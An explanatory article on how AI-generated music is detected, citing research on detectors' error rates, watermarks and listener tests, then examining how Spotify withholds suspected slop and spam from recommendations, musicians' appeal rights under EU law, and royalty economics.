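Spotify hasn't named the AI detectors it uses or published their error rates. Most public evidence about detectors comes from Deezer's research team, which has published its own designs, and from researchers who have run several detectors on the same tracks.

### From a recording to a verdict

A digital recording stores a sound wave as tens of thousands of numbers per second. Most detectors first convert these numbers into a spectrogram, an image showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. To make one, the software cuts the recording into short slices and uses a calculation called a Fourier transform to find the frequencies in each slice.

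The software next extracts features, which are measurable properties that tend to differ between AI-generated and human-made tracks. Researchers can choose the features themselves or train a neural network on thousands of labelled tracks to find useful ones. A classifier then combines the weighted features into a score, usually between 0 and 1.

The software labels a song as AI-generated if its score exceeds a threshold. In *SONICS*, Rahman, Paul and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 0.5. A streaming service could raise the threshold to reduce false positives, but it would then miss more AI-generated tracks.

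The right threshold can be hard to find. In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) tested four public detectors on 579 tracks. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector called CLAM caught 89% of the AI-generated tracks but also flagged 94% of the human-made ones. Oh then used a separate sample to set each detector's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of human-made tracks. CLAM gave so many human-made tracks in that sample the maximum score of 1 that its threshold had to be set above 1, so it flagged nothing.

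Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, found that their detector checked for traces of particular generators and classified a track as real if it found none. A low score may therefore mean only that the detector can't recognize the generator's traces. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that AI made 80% of the track.

### Why generators leave regular peaks

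Many music generators compose in a compressed form, with far fewer numbers per second than a recording, and then use a decoder to expand this into audio. The decoder usually has several layers, each of which puts zeros between the numbers it receives and smooths the result with a short filter. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Deezer's research team, proves that this process, called upsampling, creates regular peaks in the spectrum.

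A simple signal shows why. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 never changes, so its spectrum has a single peak, at a frequency of zero. If a layer doubles the sequence's length by inserting a zero after each value, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. This is the sum of a constant ½ and a part that alternates between +½ and −½. The constant still produces the peak at zero, but the alternating part adds a second one at the highest frequency the new sequence can hold, where the original signal had nothing.

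The same thing happens with larger expansions. Suppose a layer receives *f* numbers per second and makes the sequence *k* times longer. The original numbers now sit *k* places apart and still arrive *f* times per second, so the constant part of the signal becomes a regular pulse, which contains the frequency *f* and its multiples. The new sequence has *kf* numbers per second and can hold frequencies up to half of that, so the peaks lie at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on up to *kf*/2. The number of peaks is *k*/2, rounded down, plus one, so a layer that expands its input eight times produces five.

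The data inside a decoder varies, but its average is rarely zero, and this average has the same effect as a constant. The smoothing filter usually has only a few numbers, too few to flatten every peak.

Each further layer copies the peaks that earlier layers made. Encodec, a decoder used in several generators, has layers that expand the signal 8, 5, 4 and 2 times, or 320 times in total. It turns 150 numbers per second into 48,000, so its output should have 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz from zero to 24,000 Hz.

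The peaks' positions depend on how much each layer expands the signal, not on the music used in training. To check this, the Deezer team trained a decoder called DAC four times, twice on one music collection with different random starting points and once on each of two others. The peaks differed slightly in height but appeared at the same frequencies every time. A detector that relies on the peaks may therefore keep working when a company retrains its generator on new music, but may fail if the company changes the decoder's design.

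The team's detector averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the melody but leaves the peaks in place. It then subtracts the smooth background. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) calls what remains a "fakeprint", and the detector passes it to a simple classifier.

AI-generated music can contain other clues besides peaks. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) reports AI-generated piano passages with more than ten notes at once, guitar phrases that went beyond the fretboard, and singing that sounded like words but had no meaning. It also reports chord changes that didn't suit the genre, although human musicians write those too.

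### High scores on familiar music

If most of the human-made examples are classical and most of the AI-generated ones are rap, a detector can score well in a test just by telling classical music from rap. To prevent this, Afchar and colleagues passed each of 25,000 human-made tracks through nine versions of the decoders and similar software that generators use. This gave them pairs of tracks with the same music and file quality, in which only one had a decoder's traces. Their best detector was right 99.8% of the time, using less than a second of audio. It also recognised 99.9% of snippets from MusicGen, a complete generator that they hadn't used in training.

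The SONICS collection contains 49,074 songs that Rahman and colleagues made with Suno and Udio, and 48,090 human-made songs from YouTube. Their best detector, SpecTTTra, caught 96% of the AI-generated songs and wrongly flagged about 1% of the human-made ones when it analysed up to two minutes of each. With only five seconds, it caught 71% and wrongly flagged 8%. The researchers attribute the better results with longer clips to repeated verses and other patterns that don't appear in a few seconds of audio.

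The peak-based detector did about as well with far less computation. It has around 10,000 parameters, compared with about 20 million in SpecTTTra. It detected every test song from the versions of Suno and Udio that the Deezer team had used to train it, and wrongly flagged 0.03% of the human-made tracks.

These tests show that software can detect AI-generated music. But the Suno and Udio songs they used date from 2024 or earlier, so the tests provide little evidence of how well software detects music from today's generators.

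### New generators

The peak-based detector also caught nearly all songs from two versions of Suno that it hadn't seen in training, but only 40% from an unfamiliar version of Udio. The Deezer team suspects that Udio had changed its design between versions. SpecTTTra caught 96% of that version's songs when given the full songs, so it must have used clues other than the peaks. One may have been length, since the songs last only about 32 seconds and the researchers padded them with silence to two minutes.

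Afchar and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained a detector on one decoder at a time. It usually recognised tracks made with other versions of that decoder but almost always missed those made with a different kind. They compare detectors with antivirus software, which needs regular updates to catch new threats.

In *IncrementDET*, Du, Li and He (2026) tested how well detectors catch music from generators they weren't trained on. They used 12 generators released between 2023 and 2025. They left out each generator in turn, trained detectors on the other 11 and set the thresholds to flag about 5% of human-made tracks. On average, the detector SpecTTTra caught 40% of the tracks from the missing generator, and their own detector caught 68%. When they allowed only 1% of human-made tracks to be flagged, the figures fell to 24% and 57%.

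Suno's tracks were among the hardest to recognise. At a 1% false-positive rate, SpecTTTra caught 11% of them and the new detector caught 10%. Du and colleagues used more recent versions of Suno than SONICS did, but they tested only instrumental music, in five-second clips. Suno normally produces songs with vocals, and a streaming service can analyse whole tracks, so Spotify may be able to catch a larger share.

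Liu and colleagues got much better results when they left out one generator at a time. Two of their detectors, ResNet18+Spec and AST, had a balanced accuracy above 96% on every left-out generator, including Suno. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI-generated tracks a detector catches and the share of human-made tracks it passes. However, their Suno songs came from SONICS, so they were made with old versions of Suno. Du and colleagues also gave all tracks the same sampling rate and loudness, which removed some differences between files that a detector could have used.

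Updating a detector for a new generator can take only a few tracks. With 25 tracks from a new generator, the detector made by Du and colleagues caught an average of 93% of that generator's other tracks, though only 57% for Suno. It adds a small classifier for each new generator and leaves the old ones unchanged. When the researchers instead retrained SpecTTTra on 25 new tracks, it could detect the new generator's music, but its detection rate for the other generators fell from 95% to 43%. Deezer (2026) says that its commercial detector covers the most prolific generators, such as Suno and Udio, and that it can add more.

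Each added classifier is another chance to flag a human-made track by mistake. If 12 classifiers each flagged 5% of human-made tracks independently, together they would flag 46% of them (1 − 0.95¹²). In the experiment the figure was 34%, because the classifiers made some of the same mistakes. The researchers brought it back to about 4% by making each classifier's threshold stricter. Spotify also has several detectors, so its false positives would add up if it counted a track as AI-generated whenever any one of them flagged it.

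### Unfamiliar human music

Detectors can also fail on human-made music that differs from their training examples. Liu and colleagues trained nine detectors on tracks from ten generators and on human-made music from YouTube and Jamendo, a site for independent musicians. On new tracks from the same sources, five of the nine had a balanced accuracy of at least 99.5%. The researchers then tested all nine on 8,672 tracks uploaded to another site, the Free Music Archive, before 2010. Modern generators didn't exist then, so every track a detector flagged as AI-generated was a false positive.

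| Detector | Balanced accuracy on familiar sources | Unfamiliar human-made tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer's peak-based detector | 97.6% | 5.6% |
| AST | 100% | 20.2% |
| M5 | 94.3% | 24.2% |
| Q-SVM | 68.9% | 44.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.8% | 56.5% |
| ViT | 99.7% | 59.3% |
| SpecTTTra | 99.5% | 60.3% |
| RawNet2 | 82.3% | 60.4% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 100% | 71.6% |

ResNet18+Spec made almost no mistakes on familiar sources, but it flagged nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar human-made tracks as AI-generated. Its success with new generators is therefore less impressive than it looked, because a detector that flags anything unlike the human-made music it was trained on will catch tracks from many new generators but also flag many by human musicians.

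One likely reason is that the detectors learned how each source stores its files. Du and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell one collection of human-made music from the others almost perfectly, because its files were more heavily compressed. In another test, they cut human-made tracks to ten seconds and filled the rest with silence. SpecTTTra flagged all of them, because many AI-generated tracks in its training data were ten seconds long.

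Deezer's peak-based detector did best on the unfamiliar music, perhaps because the Deezer team specified the features it checks for. But it missed more than 60% of the tracks from some generators absent from its training data, so it may have made few false positives partly because it rarely flagged unfamiliar music, whether AI-generated or not.

Its false positive rate also depends on the music. Oh found that it flagged 2% of human-made tracks from the Free Music Archive but 21% of a group chosen from elsewhere on the web for being hard to classify, or 7% across both groups. The 21% figure is uncertain because it represents about eight mistakes among 38 tracks. Another detector, ArtifactNet, came first in Oh's comparison, catching 87% of AI-generated tracks and flagging 3% of human-made ones, but Oh also developed it. SpecTTTra did worse than guessing because, given one AI-generated track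 and one human-made track, it rated the AI-generated one as more likely to be AI only 30% of the time.

Commercial detectors aren't necessarily better. Liu and colleagues tried two on a smaller set of tracks. Ircam Amplify flagged 9% of human-made tracks and missed 29% of AI-generated ones. Resemble AI, whose main business is detecting fake speech, flagged 71% and missed 35%. Both were at a disadvantage because neither company had trained its software on music from the researchers' sources. But Spotify's detectors also have to handle music from any source.

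### Re-encoded and AI-assisted tracks

Musicians and distributors routinely convert recordings between file formats. Lossy formats save space by discarding some of the sound, which can include the traces a detector needs. In tests by Afchar and colleagues, heavy compression made their detector miss most AI-generated tracks, although it still recognised more than 99% of human-made ones. Further training on compressed tracks largely solved the problem. Liu and colleagues used milder compression, and four of their five best detectors still missed less than 4% of AI-generated tracks.

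Telling AI-assisted tracks from AI-generated ones is harder. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) used 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They passed one part through a decoder to give it the traces of AI-generated audio, mixed it with the untouched other part, and ran a standard detector on the mixtures.

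When only the accompaniment had the traces, the detector classified at least 97% of the songs as AI-generated. When only the vocals had them, it flagged between 12% and 89%, depending on how loud the vocals were. A person who sings her own song over an AI-generated backing track could therefore get the same verdict as someone who generated an entire song with Suno.

Separating the vocals from the accompaniment first doesn't help much, because the separation software spreads the traces across both. When only the accompaniment had the traces, the detector flagged the real vocals 95% of the time. Rigaud and colleagues did better by comparing the strength of the detector's reaction with the loudness of each part at that moment. If the reaction stops whenever the singer pauses, for example, the vocals are the likely source. But the method had trouble telling a real singer with an AI-generated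 backing from a fully AI-generated song, and the researchers didn't test it on professionally finished recordings. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating what proportion of a mixture is AI-generated.

Some AI assistance leaves nothing in the audio to detect. If a chatbot writes a song's lyrics but a musician sings and plays it, the recording contains no audio generated by a decoder.

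### What small error rates mean for Spotify

A low error rate can still affect many musicians. Suppose Spotify receives 100,000 tracks a day, of which 45,000 are AI-generated and 55,000 are human-made. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 550 human-made tracks a day, or about 200,000 a year.

If the same detector caught 90% of the AI-generated tracks, it would flag 40,500 of them a day, and only about one flag in 75 would be wrong. A larger share of flags would be wrong for older music, where AI-generated tracks are rarer. If only 1,000 of 100,000 older tracks were AI-generated, the detector would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 990, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

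Deezer claims on a sales page, *Detect AI music*, that its commercial detector has a false positive rate below 0.01%, and SoundGuys reports that the company claims 99.8% accuracy. Both figures can be true if most of the detector's errors are missed AI-generated tracks. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, the detector would have to process about 30,000 human-made tracks without a false positive. The test would also need to include many kinds of music, since Oh's results for the research version varied so much between two groups.

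| False positive rate | Where it comes from | Wrong flags per day among 55,000 human-made tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Deezer, for its commercial detector | Fewer than 6 |
| 1% | Illustration | 550 |
| 5.6% | Liu and colleagues, for Deezer's peak-based detector | 3,080 |
| 7.2% | Oh, for the same detector | 3,960 |
| 9% | Liu and colleagues, for Ircam Amplify | 4,950 |

In an October 2026 post, Spotify acknowledged that AI detection "has limitations", which fits this evidence, but musicians can't tell from that statement whether the company's detectors make six mistakes a day or several thousand. A wrong flag doesn't necessarily lead Spotify to withhold a track, because the company combines its detectors with other signals.

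### Watermarks

Generators can also deliberately add a watermark, a faint pattern in the audio that software can detect if it is designed to look for it. According to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*, both Suno and Udio add inaudible watermarks, which in theory could make it easy for Spotify to label their tracks.

A well-designed watermark should cause very few false positives, because a human-made recording is unlikely to contain the same pattern by chance. But a track without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because its generator may not add one or later processing may have damaged the pattern. Afchar and colleagues think watermarks could stop most casual users from passing off AI-generated music as their own, but warn that the technique is "far from flawless". A watermark also doesn't show how much of a track is AI-generated. For example,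 a musician might have used Suno for only one instrument.

Watermarks may become more common in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires companies to make the output of their generators detectable as AI-generated. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* cites a 2026 European Commission study of ways to mark and detect AI-generated audio. Spotify didn't list watermarks among the signals it uses to find slop and spam, but the detectors it gets from other companies may look for them.

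### Whether people can hear the difference

Human listeners are not a reliable substitute for detectors. Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries and reported that 97% couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. The participants heard three pieces of rock, two of them AI-generated. The third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

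The 97% failure rate is worse than random guessing would produce. The Independent describes the task as picking out the human-made song from the three, in which case about 67% of participants would have failed by guessing. If they instead had to judge each piece separately and get all three right, about 88% would have failed. This suggests that something about these three pieces misled them. Many may have assumed that all three were human-made, or found the old recording less natural than the new ones. The survey shows that AI-generated rock can fool most people, but three pieces aren't enough to measure how well people judge music in general.

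Rahman and colleagues used many more songs but only three listeners. In 2024, the listeners heard 25-second clips from a set of 520 and caught 66% of the AI-generated ones, but they also wrongly flagged 22% of the human-made ones. They caught 82% of the clips from one version of Suno, whose vocals often sounded mechanical, but only 23% from one version of Udio. Generators have improved since then, so people would probably do worse today. Because the listeners wrongly flagged so many human-made clips, complaints from people who judge by ear are weak evidence against a particular musician.

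### SoullessMusic and SlopTracker

Some listeners have set up their own detection services. SoullessMusic is a public database of Spotify artists whose music appears to be AI-generated. Its creator, Graeme Fulton, told 404 Media that he had seen musicians complain on Instagram about AI artists copying their songs. SlopTracker estimates how likely a track is to be AI-generated from an uploaded file or a Spotify link.

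Fulton built his detector from free software, including the SONICS models and a program that looks for fakeprints. The site also searches a track's metadata for signs of a particular generator and checks whether Wikipedia has an article on the artist. Users can submit tracks they find suspicious, and Fulton reviews these himself before adding them to the database.

Both sites flagged Slime Dot, an R&B singer with more than 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. She had denied being an "AI artist" in an interview with the magazine GQ, which at first presented the interview as "debunking the AI rumors". SoullessMusic rated her "almost certainly AI" after analysing three tracks and noting how quickly she released music. SlopTracker put the chance that Suno had made her song "Fully" at 95%. In a note later added to the interview, GQ said that Slime Dot was an AI avatar.

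The sites were apparently right about her, but one correct result doesn't show how often they are wrong. Fulton said of SoullessMusic's false positives, "it's not ideal when that happens, but it's going to happen". 404 Media says SlopTracker has the same problem because it also relies on automated detection.

SpecTTTra, the detector from the SONICS project, wrongly flagged 60% of the unfamiliar human-made tracks that Liu and colleagues tried and did worse than guessing in Oh's comparison, so its results call for caution. Fulton's other checks may catch some of these errors, but many new musicians have no Wikipedia article, and some release music quickly. His manual review helps if he finds independent evidence, such as a generator's name in the metadata, but much less if he only listens to the track.

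A mistake on one of these sites doesn't directly affect a musician's place in Spotify's recommendations, but it amounts to a public accusation that she passed off AI-generated music as her own. She may find it hard to clear her name, because a detector's score contains no specific claim she can disprove. Early drafts, separate recordings of each instrument or video of the sessions would be better evidence than a second detector's score, which might be wrong in the same way.

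## What changes for a track that is no longer recommended

People who already know a track can apparently still play it after Spotify stops recommending it, so a musician's loss depends on how many of her listeners would have come from recommendations.

### How a recommender chooses songs

With about 250 million tracks and 761 million users, Spotify has roughly 190 quadrillion pairs of track and listener. Scoring every pair would take far too much computation, so the software first makes a short list of candidates for each listener. Spotify's *The Rise (and Lessons Learned) of ML Models to Personalize Content* (2021) says the app's home page is built in two stages, gathering candidates and then ranking them. Recommenders commonly also filter the candidates before ranking them.

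To gather candidates, the software represents each track as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar tracks have similar numbers. In an interview with MLOps Community about recommenders at Spotify, Sanket Gupta described looking up the 100 or 200 items whose embeddings are nearest to a given one. According to AI Engineer, a Spotify speaker said in a 2025 talk that this step cuts millions of items to a few hundred.

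The filter then discards candidates that break a rule, however well they match the listener's taste. For example, it removes a song the listener has snoozed for 30 days. Finally, the software ranks the remaining songs by how likely the listener is to enjoy them and recommends the top ones.

Spotify hasn't said at which step it excludes withheld tracks. It could leave them out of the index it searches for candidates, or discard them after the search. Withheld tracks aren't recommended in either case, but the choice affects what else the listener hears. If 40 of 200 candidates are withheld, discarding them leaves 160, more than enough for a 30-song playlist. But for someone who likes rain sounds, 180 might be withheld, leaving only 20. The software would then have to search again or offer poorer matches.

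Excluding a track from recommendations limits its reach more than ranking it low. A low-ranked track can still reach a few listeners with unusual tastes, and its label can use Discovery Mode to improve its chances. Discovery Mode probably can't help an excluded track, because Spotify describes it as one more signal its software uses, not a way around an exclusion.

According to AI Engineer, Spotify is moving from separate recommenders towards a single model, built on a large language model, that listeners can steer. If that model picks songs directly, Spotify will still need to check them against the list of withheld tracks.

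### Which routes close and which stay open

Spotify has confirmed that withheld tracks no longer appear in its recommendations or editorial playlists. Houghton says they are excluded from Discover Weekly and Release Radar, which is a reasonable inference because Spotify describes both as recommendations.

Spotify didn't list the ways listeners can still reach a track it no longer recommends. If the track is still on the service, they should be able to play it from the artist's page, a direct link or their own playlists.

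| Route to a listener | For a withheld track | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendations | Closed | Spotify's statement |
| Editorial playlists | Closed | Spotify's statement |
| Discover Weekly and Release Radar | Closed | Houghton's inference |
| Search | Apparently open, perhaps with a lower position | Inference from Spotify's general policies |
| Artist's page and direct links | Apparently open | Inference from the track staying on Spotify |
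| Listeners' own playlists | Apparently open | Inference from the track staying on Spotify |

Search is the hardest case because Spotify also uses personalised software to choose and order the results. Spotify's *Content Actions*, a general policy page, covers content that comes close to warranting removal under its rules. This content stays available, but Spotify may recommend it less, rank it lower in search, refuse to promote it or exclude it from some features. The policy would fit tracks withheld from recommendations, but Spotify hasn't said that it applies to them.

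Even if it ranked lower in search results, a track would probably still appear when someone searched for its exact title and artist. It would be less likely to appear in a search for "sleep sounds", where thousands of tracks compete. Spotify sometimes answers a descriptive search, such as "low key country and rock", by creating a playlist. That playlist is a recommendation, so a track withheld from recommendations presumably can't appear on it.

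Spotify also leaves artists with the AI Persona label out of recommendations by default, and NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that listeners can still find them through search. Spotify makes an exception for listeners who follow an AI Persona, but hasn't said whether it does the same for followers of artists whose tracks are withheld. If it doesn't, a musician's new song could be missing even from her followers' Release Radar.

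Playlists made by other listeners could become more valuable to spammers. A track that Spotify no longer recommends can still reach a large audience if a spammer persuades or pays the owner of a popular playlist to add it.

### How much listening a track can lose

Spotify hasn't said what share of all streams comes from recommendations. The best available figure is for new-artist discoveries, more than a third of which happen in personalized "Made for You" sessions, according to a Spotify report cited in Music Tomorrow's *Inside Spotify's Recommender System*. Elsewhere Spotify says that tens of billions of discoveries happen on the service each month. The two figures may not count the same kind of discovery, so they shouldn't be multiplied to estimate how many discoveries happen in those sessions.

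One third is also an average, and individual musicians may depend on recommendations much more or much less. Hypebot's guest guide *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026) says that many artists get most of their streams from recommendations, but it gives no numbers.

To see how much this can matter, suppose two songs each gain 900 new listeners a year, and each listener plays the song twice. One song is by a musician with a following outside Spotify and gets a third of its new listeners from recommendations. The other is by a newcomer and gets two thirds from recommendations. For both songs, every five listeners bring in one more by telling friends.

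| New listeners in a year | Musician with a following | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| From recommendations | 300 | 600 |
| From friends of listeners | 180 | 180 |
| From search, links and other playlists | 420 | 120 |
| Total before withholding | 900 | 900 |
| Total after withholding | 525 | 150 |
| Streams after withholding | 1,050 | 300 |

The established musician loses 375 listeners, made up of the 300 who came from recommendations and 75 who would have heard about her through them. She stays just above the 1,000-stream royalty threshold. The newcomer loses five sixths of her audience and falls well below it.

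A spammer may lose much less than a newcomer. Bots can go straight to a track, so withholding recommendations doesn't stop their plays, and Spotify has to catch them under its separate policy on artificial streaming. People looking for rain sounds may also find a spammer's track through search. Withholding works best against people who upload thousands of songs and hope that recommendations will make a few popular.

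### Why a wrongly withheld track has trouble recovering

Spotify's *Humans + Machines* explains that listeners' reactions to songs help train the recommendation engine. A new song that a few people like can therefore get more recommendations and more plays. Removing a track from recommendations stops this process. If Spotify removed the track by mistake, it has few chances to collect the plays and saves that could correct the error.

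A few dozen plays could substantially change the estimated chance that a track is slop or spam. Suppose Spotify's evidence puts the odds at 15 to 1, a 94% chance, and that strangers skip 60% of slop and spam but only 30% of legitimate music. Each play without a skip multiplies the odds by 40/70, or about 0.57, and each skip doubles them. If 30 people hear the track and only nine skip it, the odds fall to about 1 to 17, a 6% chance that it is slop or spam.

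A track that Spotify no longer recommends may never get those 30 plays from strangers. Fans who search for it by name will probably play it to the end, but their plays are weak evidence of what other people would think of it.

Spotify could break the loop by recommending each withheld track to a few people as a test. Thirty plays for each of the 50 million tracks would total 1.5 billion, or about two per Spotify user. Each track would need more plays than that, since listeners also skip good songs that don't suit their mood, but Spotify could start with the tracks it is least sure about. It hasn't said whether it runs such tests.

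Little-known music has a similar problem even when Spotify doesn't withhold it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* notes that recommenders tend to promote what is already popular, so the "rich get richer". It describes a study of Spotify listeners which found that a recommender could steer people towards less popular music without reducing their engagement. This suggests that trying out unfamiliar songs wouldn't hurt Spotify much, although suspected slop might annoy listeners more than an obscure band would.

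The same feedback can help AI-generated music spread, because the University of Chicago study found that one AI-generated track often leads to recommendations of others. Withholding slop removes some of these recommendations, but Spotify can still recommend AI-generated tracks that it considers acceptable and hasn't excluded for another reason. The study covered releases up to late 2025, before Spotify changed its recommendation system. Repeating its measurements now would show whether recommendations still draw listeners into clusters of AI-generated music.

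### Whether musicians find out and can appeal

When Spotify announced its spam filter in September 2025, it didn't promise to tell uploaders when it tagged them, and it offered no specific way to appeal. EconoTimes, Paul and Houghton don't mention notifications or appeals in their reports on the October 2026 post.

Spotify's general policy, *Content Actions*, says that options for appeal vary by location and tells people to follow the instructions in the notification they "may have received", so a musician who gets no notification has no instructions to follow. Spotify's help page for artists, *Prohibited content*, covers copyright infringement and illegal content and refers to the general Platform Rules, but doesn't mention slop, spam or appeals.

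Spotify for Artists, the company's dashboard for musicians, shows where a song's streams come from. If a song suddenly gets no streams from personalized playlists, Spotify may have excluded it from recommendations. But a song can also lose recommendations as it ages or listeners lose interest, and a new song may never have had any, so the figures can't confirm that Spotify excluded it.

Spotify handles the AI Persona label more openly. It says it notifies artists when its reviewers apply the label, and artists can accept it or appeal. According to Hypebot, the label stays if the artist does nothing, and Spotify makes the final decision. Complete Music Update (2026) expects Spotify to mislabel some real artists, especially those with little social media presence or with AI-made photos and artwork. It welcomes the appeals but notes that they mean more admin for artists. Reviewing appeals about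 withheld tracks could take far more work, because Spotify has withheld tens of millions of tracks and labelled thousands of profiles.

The documented complaints by human musicians mostly concern removals, which are easy to notice. Wieduwilt reports in *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* that Ditto Music, the distributor for an independent artist called JKLN, pulled her song "I Need U" from Apple Music, iTunes and other services after flagging it as AI-generated. JKLN said she had written, produced, recorded and mixed it herself. The song was still on Spotify. The distributor made the mistake, but it shows how a false positive can affect someone who used no generator.

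JKLN could post a video about her missing song because anyone could check that it was gone. If Spotify had only stopped recommending it, the song would have looked the same as before, and she might have blamed the lack of listeners on bad luck. The small number of complaints about tracks no longer being recommended is therefore poor evidence that Spotify rarely makes mistakes.

Musicians can struggle to get a decision reversed even when they know what happened. The distributor RouteNote tells its customers that when Spotify removes a release for artificial streaming, the removal is generally final and RouteNote can't dispute it for them. Some affected artists suspect that strangers added their songs to playlists that bots were playing. Some have succeeded by appealing to Spotify directly. Others say Spotify's support staff sent them to their distributor, which sent them back to Spotify. A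 musician who believes Spotify has wrongly stopped recommending a track could face the same runaround, without a removal notice to show.

### Whether EU law requires an explanation

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content because it is illegal or against their terms. The rule covers demotion as well as removal. The service must state the facts behind its decision, whether it used automated means, and how the affected user can challenge it. If the rule applies to tracks withheld from recommendations, Spotify must tell the affected users about its decision.

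It isn't clear whether music on Spotify falls under the rule, which applies to hosting services. A hosting service stores information that its users provide and ask it to store. Spotify has a contact page for the Act and publishes user numbers under it, so it accepts that the Act covers at least part of its service. But that part could be material such as podcasts and listeners' playlists. Spotify distinguishes user-generated content from licensed content, and licensed content accounts for the vast majority of listening.

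Spotify could argue that it licenses music, as a film service licenses films, and doesn't host it for users. That argument is stronger for a record company's catalogue, for which Spotify has negotiated a contract, than for a song that a musician sent through DistroKid, because nobody at Spotify chose that song and the musician paid a distributor to get it stored there. Even if the Act covers the song, Spotify might owe the explanation to the distributor, which supplied the file, and the musician would depend on the distributor to pass it on.

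Article 17 requires an explanation only if Spotify restricts a track because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Spam tactics could well break those terms, but a dull, carelessly made song may not violate any rule. Spotify could say it merely expects listeners to dislike the song, as it does whenever it ranks one song below another. A musician whose track Spotify withholds only as slop may therefore have less right to an explanation than someone it accuses of spamming.

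There is also an exemption for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". It covers someone who uploads one recording 500 times under altered titles to collect royalties, but not a musician with six songs of her own, even if Spotify's software wrongly treats her as a spammer. Because the exemption depends on what the content is, Spotify could owe her an explanation without knowing it. To be safe, it would have to notify every uploader who might be legitimate, including some spammers.

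Mass uploaders most likely have no claim under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, but an honest musician whose tracks were wrongly tagged as spam has a plausible one. Before such a claim could succeed, a court or regulator would have to decide that the Act covers music delivered by distributors.

### Withholding compared with removal

If Spotify wrongly classifies a song as slop or spam, withholding it from recommendations does less damage than removing it from the service. The musician's existing fans can keep playing the song, her links still work, and the song stays in listeners' playlists. Spotify can also reverse the decision by deleting a tag, without asking the distributor to deliver the song again.

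Wrongly withholding a track from recommendations does less harm than wrongly removing it, so Spotify can reasonably withhold tracks on weaker evidence. But weaker evidence leads to more mistakes, which can do more harm in total. Suppose 1% of removed tracks and 6% of withheld tracks are legitimate, and each legitimate track resembles the established musician's song in the example above. Removing 1,000 tracks would then include ten mistakes and lose musicians 9,000 listeners a year, while withholding 1,000 tracks would include 60 mistakes and lose them 22,500.

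Withholding a song from recommendations is easy to reverse in principle, but a mistake can also last longer because somebody has to notice it first. If the established musician gets a wrongful removal reversed after a month, she loses about 75 listeners. If Spotify withholds her song from recommendations and she never finds out, she loses 375 every year.

Spotify has a reason not to notify uploaders when it stops recommending their tracks, since spammers would learn that they need to change tactics. But a spammer with thousands of tracks can work this out anyway by uploading them in different ways and comparing how many recommendations each group gets. A musician who releases six songs a year has too few to make that comparison. Spotify could help her without notifying everyone, for example by letting verified artists check whether any of their tracks have been withheld from recommendations.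 New musicians who haven't yet qualified for verification still wouldn't know, and they often depend most on recommendations.

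## What spam tracks cost other artists in royalties

Spotify hasn't said it stops paying royalties on tracks it withholds from recommendations. These tracks can presumably still earn money if enough people find them another way, or if bots play them and Spotify doesn't notice. Any royalties they earn reduce other musicians' income, because all rights holders share the same pool.

### The pro-rata formula

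Spotify puts roughly two thirds of its music revenue into the royalty pool, which it divides pro rata:

payment = royalty pool × (the rights holder's streams ÷ all counted streams)

Spotify does this calculation separately for each of its more than 180 markets. A fake stream increases the total number of streams but adds little or no money to the pool, so all other streams are worth slightly less.

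Suppose a streaming service divides $100 million among 10 billion streams, or one cent per stream. If 2% of the streams are of AI-generated tracks, those tracks earn $2 million. Now suppose 85% of those 200 million streams are fraudulent and the service excludes them from the count. The AI-generated tracks then have 30 million of the remaining 9.83 billion streams and earn about $305,000. The other $1.7 million goes to everyone else, and each remaining stream is worth 1.017 cents.

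| AI-generated tracks' share of streams | Their royalties if every stream counts | Their royalties without the fraudulent 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $151,000 |
| 2% | $2 million | $305,000 |
| 3% | $3 million | $462,000 |

These rates are for Deezer; Spotify hasn't published its own. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an October announcement from Deezer, Wendel (2026) reported that fully AI-generated music made up 1–3% of the service's streams and that up to 85% of the streams of that music were fraudulent in 2025. The fraud rate varied from month to month, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*, so 85% is the maximum. At 70%, the tracks in the example would earn about $609,000, twice as much as at 85%.

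The rates on Spotify could be quite different. Deezer keeps all the AI-generated music it detects out of its recommendations, so few people come across that music by accident, and bots account for a larger share of the plays it gets. Spotify still recommends some AI-generated music. Deezer also sells its AI detector to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise fraud.

### The 1,000-stream minimum

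Since April 2024, Spotify's royalty formula has left out tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in 12 months. A track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder. The German music information centre miz gives the number as 50.

Spotify doesn't pay for streams from the months before a track qualifies. If a new song gets 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second, it earns royalties on only the 500. A track can lose eligibility later if its audience shrinks. The rule doesn't affect songwriters' royalties, which Spotify calculates separately.

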